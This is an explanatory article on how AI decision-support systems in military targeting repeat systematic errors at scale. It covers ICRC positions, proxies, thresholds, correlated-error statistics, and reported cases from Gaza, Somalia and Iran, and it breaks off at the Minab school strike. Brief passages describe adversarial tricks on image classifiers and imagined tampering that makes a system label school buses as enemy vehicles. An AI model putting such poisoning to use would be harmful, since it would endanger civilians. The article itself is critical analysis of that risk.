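# Systematic error repeated at scale in AI-supported military targeting

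## AI targeting support, the law of war and the ICRC's argument

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to help decide whom and what to attack. When a person still makes the decision, the software is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), which processes data to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, has warned since 2019 that such systems may endanger civilians, while accepting that they may also help to protect them. Much of the worry is about scale, because flawed software can repeat a mistake whenever it receives the same kind of photograph, while an analyst who misreads one photograph makes only one mistake. The software's repeated errors are systematic (they have a common cause) rather than random (independent from case to case).

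### Between the data and the strike

In its 2024 report on the challenges facing the law of war, the ICRC gave a hypothetical example of how AI might use satellite imagery, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals to support targeting. One system classifies objects in drone footage and flags possible targets. A second uses that output to run simulations and recommend a weapon, and a third might use it to forecast how the enemy will respond. A commander then decides whether to attack. The ICRC notes that commanders in some states already work with a computerised estimate of the civilian casualties an attack would cause.

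Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it does not know which specific target it will hit, or exactly when and where. The user of an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) can know all of this, because the system proposes a particular building or person and a human accepts or rejects the proposal.

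The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is whether a person decides to attack, not whether the system uses AI. Air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons, and the ICRC points out that they generally run on simple rule-based software. A targeting process that relies heavily on AI is still decision support if a person makes the decision. According to the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), software that directly initiates an attack, rather than advising on one, is in effect an autonomous weapon. The distinction therefore depends on how much the person actually decides. If an officer approves every recommendation after a glance, the process is formally decision support but works much like an autonomous weapon.

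### The ICRC and the rules on attack

In the Geneva Conventions of 1949, states gave the ICRC a mandate to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict. The ICRC is neutral and independent, and it also promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Governments take its interpretations of IHL seriously but are not bound by them.

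The main IHL rules on targeting are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Distinction allows attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. An attacker in doubt about a person must treat that person as a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm, for instance by choosing a different weapon.

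All of these require a judgement about one attack in its own circumstances. To explain a difficulty with autonomous weapons, the ICRC gives the example of a taxi that soldiers requisition for a ride to the front. The taxi can be a military objective during the ride, but destroying it at any other time is unlikely to bring any military advantage. The same difficulty applies to any software that sorts objects by appearance, since the taxi looks much the same before, during and after the ride.

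### The ICRC's position, 2019 to 2026

In the 2019 paper, the ICRC said that decision-support systems might help people make better decisions and reduce the risk to civilians by analysing more information faster, but might also lead to worse decisions and violations of IHL because of the technology's limits. It was mostly concerned with the limits of machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers may find it hard to tell what such a system has learned, and it may respond differently to the same situation. Users often cannot work out how it got from input to output. It may also be biased because of gaps in its training data or the weight it gives to some of the data. The ICRC expected the data problem to be serious in war, where good, representative data are scarce.

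As one example, the ICRC cited researchers who had tricked an image classifier into labelling a 3D-printed turtle a rifle. As a remedy, it suggested that armed forces might need to design and use these systems so that they inform decisions at "human speed". At this stage the ICRC had described defects that a targeting tool might have, but had not yet connected them to the number of attacks that might follow.

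Five years later, the ICRC was more specific and more pessimistic in its Challenges Report (ICRC, 2024). The report is the sixth in a series that the ICRC prepares for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent and uses to set out its institutional positions. The ICRC wrote that adding AI to decision support "can increase the rate of unforeseen errors" and spread biases, particularly against people of a certain age, gender or ethnicity or people with disabilities. It also wrote that when several systems feed into one process, an error in one can "cascade" through the planning. In the drone-footage chain, if the first system labelled a farm truck a rocket launcher, the second would receive that label and might recommend a weapon suited to destroying rocket launchers.

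The report's separate warning about scale concerns human policy more than software defects, because the software may be working exactly as its owners intended. The ICRC argued that AI cannot repair a targeting policy that breaks IHL, and that applying AI to such a policy will reproduce the harm, and probably worsen it, "faster and on a larger scale". The report's introduction makes a similar point about algorithms trained on overly permissive targeting rules.

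The ICRC thought AI decision support systems were poorly suited to inferring the purpose behind a person's action or an enemy's intention, and better suited to problems with a finite set of outcomes and plenty of test data, such as logistics or the choice between available weapons. It also observed that militaries appear to be building datasets that help them recognise targets, but that it is unclear whether they are investing as much in data on people and objects that are not lawful targets. This matters for false positives, in which a system wrongly marks a person or object as a lawful target.

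The report concedes that careful use of AI may give commanders a quicker and fuller picture and so improve compliance with IHL. In cities, AI tools could gather and summarise online sources on where civilians are. They could also help planners pick the weapon that does least incidental harm. The ICRC urged armed forces to build systems specifically for protection, such as tools that track civilian populations and alert troops to them, or that recognise protective emblems.

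Much of the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, repeats this material almost word for word. The General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI. The 2024 text said that AI might "perpetuate and propagate" biases, while the submission says it might "perpetuate or amplify" them. The submission also cites "research" instead of "trends" as indicating that the problems grow with more complex AI. It now says that the cascade happens only "in some cases", but that it can run across an entire planning process. None of this material includes a measured error rate for any military system, so the claim that AI can raise the rate of errors is still only about what is possible.

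The submission adds that even good data may fail to reflect a particular conflict, and that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. The model may then need re-evaluation or retraining. A system can therefore become unreliable even if its software has not changed, and tests it passed before the war would offer little reassurance. The ICRC also attached a list of preliminary recommendations on AI-DSS.

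By June 2026 the ICRC had adopted a harsher tone. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI opens by saying that these technologies "often increase risks and cause significant harm" instead of making battlefields safer. The page gives no evidence for "often". It lists AI-DSS among three applications of particular concern, alongside autonomous weapons and cyber operations, and attributes to them an "inherent unreliability and unpredictability". In a longer version on one of its country websites, the ICRC restates the benefits it had conceded in 2024 and adds that AI-DSS "can amplify the speed and scale of errors", especially if users fail to exercise independent judgement. This is the closest the ICRC comes to the argument about repeated error, and it appears in a public explainer, not in one of the legal reports.

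In October the ICRC published *Frequently asked questions* (2026), a page on AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) in armed conflict. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's legal team on warfare, told the journalist Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that "targets are created at higher speed and higher frequency" and that forces then strike them sooner. On 24 November the ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should take hostilities beyond human control. The term "method" covers some uses of AI, because the ICRC counts AI that influences how forces use their weapons among the methods of warfare.

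The ICRC still asks governments for quite different measures on the two kinds of system. It wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, with bans on unpredictable ones and those that target people. It renewed that call with the UN Secretary-General in August 2026, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. For AI-DSS it has relied mainly on existing law and its own recommendations, although Gisel told Gault that any support system that takes the human out of the chain leading to a strike needs specific limits.

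Some other texts carry the ICRC's name without stating its position. A March 2024 report, produced with the Geneva Academy, records a consultation with outside experts. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, also from 2024, is an expert report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, and the ICRC published its own observations on it separately. In its 2025 footnotes, however, the ICRC lists itself as the author of Holland Michel's report and cites pages 31 and 54 on cascading errors.

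*Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), a post on the ICRC's blog, questioned the benefits that advocates claim for AI in reducing civilian harm and speeding up operations. Stewart and Hinds were ICRC advisers, one military and one legal, but a blog post is not an institutional position. This is even clearer for guest posts such as *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros, 2024), which described armed forces as deploying AI "hastily" to help select and engage targets.

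### The argument, step by step

The ICRC's main texts contain most of the steps in an argument about repeated error, but none of them combines those steps. The reconstruction below includes notes on how much of each step is the ICRC's own.

1. One model applies the same learned rule to every case it receives. This premise is an addition. The nearest wording is the ICRC's remark in 2019 that machine-learning systems "build their own rules" from data.
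2. Data from war make it likely that the learned rule is wrong for some kinds of case. This is the ICRC's own premise. It wrote in 2019 that representative data are scarce, in 2024 that enemies deceive one another, and in 2025 that conditions change after training.
3. The system produces recommendations quickly and in large numbers. The ICRC has discussed speed at length. On numbers there is less: the ICRC wrote in June 2026 that AI could increase the "pace and scale" of warfare, and Gisel spoke of higher frequency.
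4. The people who review the recommendations tend to defer to them, above all under stress. This is the ICRC's own premise. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question, appears in its texts from 2019 onwards. In 2024 the ICRC added that a user might end up as a "human rubber stamp".
5. So one flaw can cause many mistaken or unlawful attacks before anyone notices. The ICRC supplies about half of this, in its line about the speed and scale of errors. The words "before anyone notices" are an addition.

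The ICRC's best-known sentences cover less of the problem of repeated systematic error than readers might easily assume. A cascade occurs within one planning process. A wrong label at the start distorts everything that planners build on it, and the result may be a single bad strike. Repetition occurs across many separate targets and does not require a chain of systems. A higher error rate is a third danger, distinct from repetition because a hundred extra mistakes could have a hundred unrelated causes. These dangers can combine if many planning processes share the flawed system, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

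The premise that a model applies one rule throughout is also in tension with the ICRC's own observation that a machine-learning system may respond differently to the same situation. If outputs vary, the error will not affect every case of a given kind. A weaker form of the premise still holds, because a model can be inconsistent in single cases and still tend to err in the same direction over thousands of them. The premise holds best for a fixed version of a model, since a system that keeps learning after deployment may lose an old flaw or develop a new one.

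The benefits that the ICRC concedes do not refute the argument, because a targeting system could reduce civilian harm on average and still be repeatedly wrong about one type of vehicle or one pattern of phone use. A better objection is that errors with a common cause can be fixed together. Once somebody finds the flaw, one correction can fix every later case, whereas the scattered misjudgements of individual analysts have no single fix. But somebody has to find the flaw first. When reviewers defer to the system, they let wrong recommendations become attacks, and they also remove one of the likelier ways of discovering that the recommendations are wrong.

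## How one flaw produces many wrong recommendations

If a recognition model's training data included no farm trucks loaded with irrigation pipes, the model may label every such truck a rocket launcher. Running the software again produces the same label, whereas a second look will often catch a tired analyst's mistakes, which are random and spread across many kinds of people and objects.

Most writing on military AI discusses systematic error as bias. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using that word for "systemically skewed performance" that leads to unjustified differences in how a system behaves. Systematic error is a wider idea that includes the mistake about the pipes, which involves no prejudice against anyone but would still harm farmers.

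*The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) classifies bias by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through the data and labels that people choose. Technical bias comes from design, for instance when a model recognises rare categories poorly because it had few examples of them. Emergent bias develops as people use the system in a particular setting. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) makes a similar division. It draws on published literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases, so its examples show how errors could arise but not how often they do.

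### Training data and labels

A model trained on labelled examples will also learn any mistakes in the labels. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". If developers used similarly broad definitions to label their training data, the staff of such organisations would count as militants, and the model would search for more people like them. Human Rights Watch raises this only as a possibility because it had no access to the data.

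Missing labels can also cause errors. In a 2023 presentation, an Israeli intelligence officer described a tool that learns from data on people already suspected of militancy and on an unlabelled general population. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender, which scores Gaza's residents for suspected links to armed groups, or one built on the same technology. If a person is wrongly suspected, the model learns a false pattern from their data, and there may be no confirmed civilians in the data to correct it.

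Data can also be accurate but leave people out. In one of the SIPRI examples, a system trained without images of people in wheelchairs fails to detect them near a target. The target itself may be lawful, but the estimate of civilian harm will be too low whenever wheelchair users are present. The workshop also considered a weapon that recognised surrender only as two arms raised above the head. People who surrender in some other way would all risk being attacked.

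### Proxies

Sensors cannot detect membership of an armed group, so developers use proxies, measurable stand-ins such as phone contacts, travel or carrying a rifle. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status when many migrant workers use them too. The resulting error is systematic because these workers have a lasting, innocent reason to use the cards, so someone who buys a new one every month meets the criterion each time.

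Social connections are a particularly weak proxy. Viveros warns that a system might classify people as targets because they once attended the same school as a combatant. Human Rights Watch looked for clues to how Lavender works in a 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book's possible grounds for suspicion include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phone or address. Relatives, neighbours and shopkeepers may all have social links to militants, and these links will be most common where an armed group lives among civilians.

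### Thresholds and rare targets

Even a good scoring model will produce many false positives if its users set the threshold too low. The threshold is the score at which a person becomes a possible target. Setting it is a policy choice that affects everyone the system scores. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) observes that the threshold for positive identification affects how well a campaign distinguishes targets from civilians.

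A low threshold does more damage when real targets are rarer. Suppose 30,000 fighters live in a population of 1,000,000, and a system detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of the civilians. It flags 27,000 fighters and 9,700 of the 970,000 civilians, so more than a quarter of the people on the list are civilians.

Suppose commanders then lower the threshold to get more targets, so that the system detects 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 3% of civilians. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians, and just over half the people on it are now civilians. With the original threshold but only 3,000 fighters in the population, nearly four in five of the people flagged would be civilians.

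The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a much more extreme version of this problem. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of NSA slides from June 2012 about a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The analysts had records on about 55 million phones, but only seven known courier phones to learn from. They trained a model on six of the seven, tested whether it could pick out the remaining one from other Pakistani phones, and repeated the test for each. In the slides, the NSA boasts of very low false-alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". When set to miss half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* puts this at about 99,000 phones across the whole database.

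The NSA then added phone numbers taken from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%, which is still about 4,400 phones. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a hypothetical figure, and the model found half of them, about nine in ten flags would be wrong. The miss rate is also unreliable because it comes from seven test phones, so one more hit or miss would change it by 14 percentage points. The statistician Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

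That title claims more than the slides support. They describe a search for people of interest and do not show that anyone died because of a score. The analysts looked at the 500 highest scores instead of treating every flag as a hit. But among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, they linked the highest-scoring one to an Al Jazeera journalist. A reporter who travels to meet militants may move much as a courier does.

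### Change and deception

The rise in disability during war is one example of data drift, in which conditions move away from those in the training data. SIPRI cites research in which the share of people with disabilities rose from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. SIPRI also warns that a system with little data on certain impairments might classify shouting or a failure to respond as hostile. That error would threaten more people as the war goes on.

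A proxy can suddenly stop being meaningful when people's behavior changes. In October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. If a model had already been trained to treat frequent changes of address as suspicious, ordinary families who kept moving would then have matched that pattern. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether Lavender uses this signal. There is firmer evidence of outdated data in another tool. Human Rights Watch found population figures that matched a ten-year-old census in files that the military had put online, apparently by mistake. The files appeared to relate to monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm.

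The ICRC stresses that the enemy also adapts. This can make a proxy less accurate in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a system treats prepaid phone use as a sign that someone is a fighter, and 1,000 fighters and 1,000 migrant workers use prepaid phones. The proxy is right half the time. If the fighters learn that these phones attract attention and all but 100 of them switch, the system will pick out 100 fighters and 1,000 workers, and the proxy will be right one time in eleven.

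Deception by an adversary could also introduce a flaw. Stewart and Hinds imagine an attacker tampering with a targeting system so that it identifies school buses as enemy vehicles. Viveros suggests that fighters who misuse a single school bus or ambulance could lead a system to treat all of them as legitimate targets. One example is unlikely to have that effect on a model trained on many thousands of vehicles, but the effect is more plausible in a system with only a handful of labelled cases, as the NSA had, or in one that keeps updating itself on recent events.

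### Errors passed down a chain

*Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows one fictional attack through several systems. Software translates an intercepted text message as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol, and registration records link the phone to a man called Christo. Another system gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, the cut-off for classing someone as a member of the enemy force. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. A drone's recognition software then reports men of military age loading crates onto trucks.

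Part of the evidence behind Christo's score consists of social media posts, which the analyst also reads in machine translation. If the translation software handles the dialect badly, it could make the original message look alarming and the posts seem to confirm it. The analyst would then mistake the effects of one fault for two separate pieces of evidence. If the army uses that software on every message in the region, the error also repeats across many other targets, so a cascade and a repeated error occur together.

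Chains of systems also lose accuracy without a shared flaw. In a hypothetical chain of four systems that are each right 95% of the time, about 19% of results will be wrong if errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result. A good analyst might catch some errors between steps, but that gets harder as the chain grows. Stewart and Hinds argue that after several layers of analysis, it becomes almost impossible to verify the final output or trace the source of an error.

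### Volume, correlation and checking

In a hypothetical example, a staff makes 100 target recommendations with a 10% error rate, and an AI system makes 1,000 with a 5% error rate. The staff gets 10 wrong and the system gets 50. The system has half the error rate but makes five times as many mistakes because it makes ten times as many recommendations. This would be true whether or not the mistakes shared a cause. If a force used the system to make only 100 recommendations, it would get 5 wrong instead of 10.

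What a common cause changes is the spread of possible outcomes. Take N recommendations, each with a probability p of being wrong, and let r be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The expected number wrong is Np, whatever r is. The variance is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

For 1,000 recommendations at a 10% error rate, the expected number of errors is 100. If the errors are independent (r = 0), the variance is 90 and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so almost every batch will contain between 70 and 130 errors. If the correlation is 0.1, the variance is 100.9 times as large and the standard deviation rises to about 95. This modest correlation has a large effect because it applies to every pair of recommendations, and 1,000 recommendations form almost half a million pairs.

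In one standard model of clustered errors, the beta-binomial, a batch with this correlation has roughly a one-in-seven chance of containing 200 or more errors, which would almost never happen if errors were independent. It also has nearly a one-in-five chance of containing 20 or fewer. So correlation on its own does not raise the expected harm, but it makes both very bad and very good batches more likely. A force that starts with a good batch may trust the system more than it should. In a bad batch, the errors may fall mostly on one group, such as the migrant workers with prepaid phones.

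Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a false identification by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. The number of wrong attacks therefore depends on how many errors reviewers stop. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If a reviewer has independent evidence and catches 80% of them, 20 remain, but if the reviewer consults the same flawed data and catches 10%, 90 remain.

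The number of checks matters less than where their information comes from. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends corroborating a model's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. Phone signals would be a poor check if the model had already used phone data to pick the person. Similarly, having three officers review the same contact list would add little to a review by one.

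Weak review and high volume multiply each other's effect on the number of errors that survive. If 100 recommendations have a 10% error rate and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 2 survive. If 1,000 recommendations have a 5% error rate and the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors, 45 survive. The argument about repeated error is strongest when review is weak and volume is high, and it does not require the machine to be less accurate than the people it replaces.

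### Whether human analysts err together too

Human analysts can also share errors, because armies train them in the same doctrine, give them the same intelligence reports and often recruit them from similar backgrounds. If the doctrine treats any man of fighting age near a weapons store as a fighter, they will all tend to make the same mistake. It would therefore be unfair to compare a flawed model with a thousand analysts who make unrelated mistakes. The SIPRI report acknowledges that militaries used proxies in targeting before AI. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* accepts that AI did not cause the civilian deaths it examines, but argues that AI amplified existing failures and sped up their effects.

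This objection is largely right. Human errors are also correlated to some degree, and even a correlation of 0.02 would raise the standard deviation in the example above from 9.5 to about 43. The case against the machine must therefore be that its errors are more closely correlated than human ones, or that it makes more recommendations before anyone intervenes. Both seem likely. Analysts differ in experience and attention, and one who grew up around farms may recognise the pipes. Even analysts who share a prejudice need many hours to produce 1,000 target files. Bruun and Bo similarly call bias an old military problem that AI worsens through speed, scale and opacity. But there seems to be no published comparison of how closely correlated human and machine errors are in targeting.

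Replacing the machine with people may not fully remove its errors. Bode and Bhila cite research that found people can inherit an AI system's bias and keep repeating it after they stop using the system. An analyst who has spent months approving a model's choices may no longer be a fully independent check on that model.

### Correcting the flaw everywhere at once

One correction can fix every later case, which is a considerable advantage when developers can test for the error in advance. For example, they can photograph farm trucks carrying different loads, check how the model classifies them and correct any errors before an attack. SIPRI suggests that legal reviews of new weapons could similarly test whether results are worse for some demographic groups.

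This is harder for judgements about people, because a test needs cases in which somebody knows the right answer, and there are few such cases for secret membership of an armed group. SIPRI notes that more representative data may also require more surveillance of the local population. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

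That leaves correction during the war, which depends on reliable feedback about who was struck. Attackers seldom get it. They often don't control the ground afterwards, and a destroyed building may hold little evidence of what its occupants were doing. A dead man's family is best placed to say that he was a baker, but the attacker may be unable to reach them or may not believe them. Human Rights Watch adds that unreliable inferences may be invisible both at the time of use and in later reports.

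Bad feedback can be worse than none. Bode and Bhila describe a system that repeatedly marks people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood as threats and then uses its own output as confirmation. If a force records everyone it kills on a system's advice as a militant and trains the next version on those records, its errors will be counted as successes. The NSA slides show a milder form of the problem. The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, but this mainly showed that the model's scores matched earlier suspicions.

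Even when feedback eventually exposes a flaw, wrong recommendations accumulate in the meantime. A hypothetical system that makes 100 recommendations a day with a 5% error rate would make 150 wrong ones if the flaw took 30 days to find and fix. A repair cannot undo the attacks that followed from them, which is why Human Rights Watch rejects the later withdrawal of a faulty system as a sufficient safeguard and says that developers must not do their trial and error on a battlefield. The new version may also have flaws, which an update sent to every unit at once will spread just as widely.

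## What is known from Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Armed forces rarely publish their targeting software's error rates, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials and casualty monitors. Lavender in Gaza is the best-documented case of one system making the same kinds of mistake about many people. The evidence from Somalia is a before-and-after comparison that cannot isolate the effect of AI. The evidence from Iran concerns a single school, which US forces apparently hit because of an old database entry.

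### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has reportedly used an AI system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings and other structures as targets, and another called Lavender to mark people. According to The Conversation, a third system called Where's Daddy? alerts the military when someone marked by Lavender returns home, often to their family.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day, of which the military attacked about half. The comparison exaggerates the software's effect because it sets a day of war against a mostly peaceful year. In early November 2023 the military said it had identified more than 12,000 targets in less than a month of war, but that total covers its whole targeting division.

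Nobody has published an error rate for Gospel, so outsiders cannot tell whether its mistakes are systematic. The Israeli military has said it aims for a complete match between the system's recommendation and an analyst's own identification, but this check is weak if the system and the analyst rely on the same outdated map.

Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call. All six had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones. In the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without checking the reasons or looking at the raw intelligence. One said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target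 was a man.

The reported 10% error rate comes from the army's own check. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then approved wide use of the system. Abraham describes the reviewers' criterion in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's police and ministries, so a policeman might be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If the reviewers used the looser criterion, the share of civilians on the list was probably above 10%.

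Lavender's mistakes followed patterns. It wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. One officer told Abraham that most of the errors came from phones that had changed hands. This error is systematic because anyone who takes over a militant's phone may be flagged because of its previous owner. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender blamed some of the problem on labelling. The trainers had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers, which made the model more likely to flag other civilians who communicate in similar ways.

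The 20-second review could do little about most of these errors. Officers checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks and a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son.

An error rate of 10% would mean that the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, but nobody has published how many of those marked the military attacked, so the number Israel killed by mistake can't be estimated from this figure. One officer said the total kept changing with the army's definition of an operative, so a rate measured on one list may not hold for a longer or shorter one. The rate is approximate even for the list it was measured on. If the sample had 300 people, a result of 10% would be compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 14%.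 The rate also leaves out everyone else in the building. A strike on a marked man at home could kill his family whether or not he was marked correctly, and if he was, the army would not count their deaths as an error.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. This seems inconsistent with the 2023 presentation in which an Israeli officer described a tool that learns from known suspects to find new ones. Both sides could be partly right if written rules required an independent examination and officers in the first weeks did not carry one out. The military has not released the records that would settle the matter.

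Much of the killing that the officers described would have happened even if Lavender had made no errors. They said the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. In 100 strikes on supposed low-ranking militants, a 10% error rate would mean ten misidentified men. The limit of 15 would have allowed up to 1,500 bystander deaths, 150 of them in the ten mistaken strikes. A perfect model would have prevented those ten strikes, but the rules would still have allowed up to 1,350 bystander deaths in the other 90. The military denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said it weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike.

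Later disclosures have not produced a better estimate of the error rate. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May that year, when the overall death toll in Gaza was about 53,000. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they do not show how many of the other deaths resulted from a wrong identification and how many were of bystanders whom the rules allowed officers to kill.

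In an account from February 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that an AI system had apparently mistaken a list of school pupils for potential militants. A spreadsheet called "finals", with at least 1,000 names from an exam list, was the only incriminating evidence in several people's files. The officer opened a file and noticed the mistake before anyone acted on it, but one misread document could have put hundreds of teenagers under suspicion. An officer who checked only that each target was male would have missed the error for every boy on the list.

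### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, began with computer vision software that detects people and vehicles in drone footage. It now includes the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines many sources of data and helps staff plan strikes. The journalist Katrina Manson reported in a 2026 book that US forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after it, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. The table gives his figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is calculated from them by division.

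| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 out of 64 to 32 out of 153, but a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

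US policy in Somalia changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, then head of US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". US forces had been allowed to attack suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States, but the new rules allowed attacks on anyone deemed a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

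These changes could explain the whole increase. Amnesty International's count had already risen to at least 35 air strikes in 2017, before Maven could have had much effect, and it reached at least 47 in 2018, as the Mail & Guardian reported. But the new rules were also in force for the last nine months of Shabibi's "before" period, so his comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy either. Maven was partly meant to speed up targeting, and the looser rules let forces target more people, so the two may have increased strikes together.

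Shabibi (2026) concludes in *Maven's dawn* that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he accepts that other factors contributed. He cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not because, he explains, the US military keeps this information classified. The data therefore cannot rule out that AI prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more, but they undercut any claim that introducing AI visibly made the campaign safer for civilians.

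Nobody has identified a particular error that Maven repeated in Somalia, but there is some evidence about its accuracy elsewhere. According to Manson, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Air Force Times cites figures from 2024 in which Maven was about 60% accurate and human analysts were 84% accurate, with Maven falling below 30% in bad conditions. Bad weather affects every image taken in it, so the errors it causes are systematic. But accuracy figures combine missed objects with mislabeled ones, and only mislabeling puts civilians on a target list.

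Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which accurate detection may have led to civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor called Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but a person misjudged who was in it, a mistake that commanders have more chances to make as detection improves.

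Palantir told Shabibi that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. His article includes no reply from the Pentagon. When Amnesty reported civilian deaths in Somalia in the earlier period, the US military's Africa Command replied that the findings did not "appear likely" given intelligence it could not disclose.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

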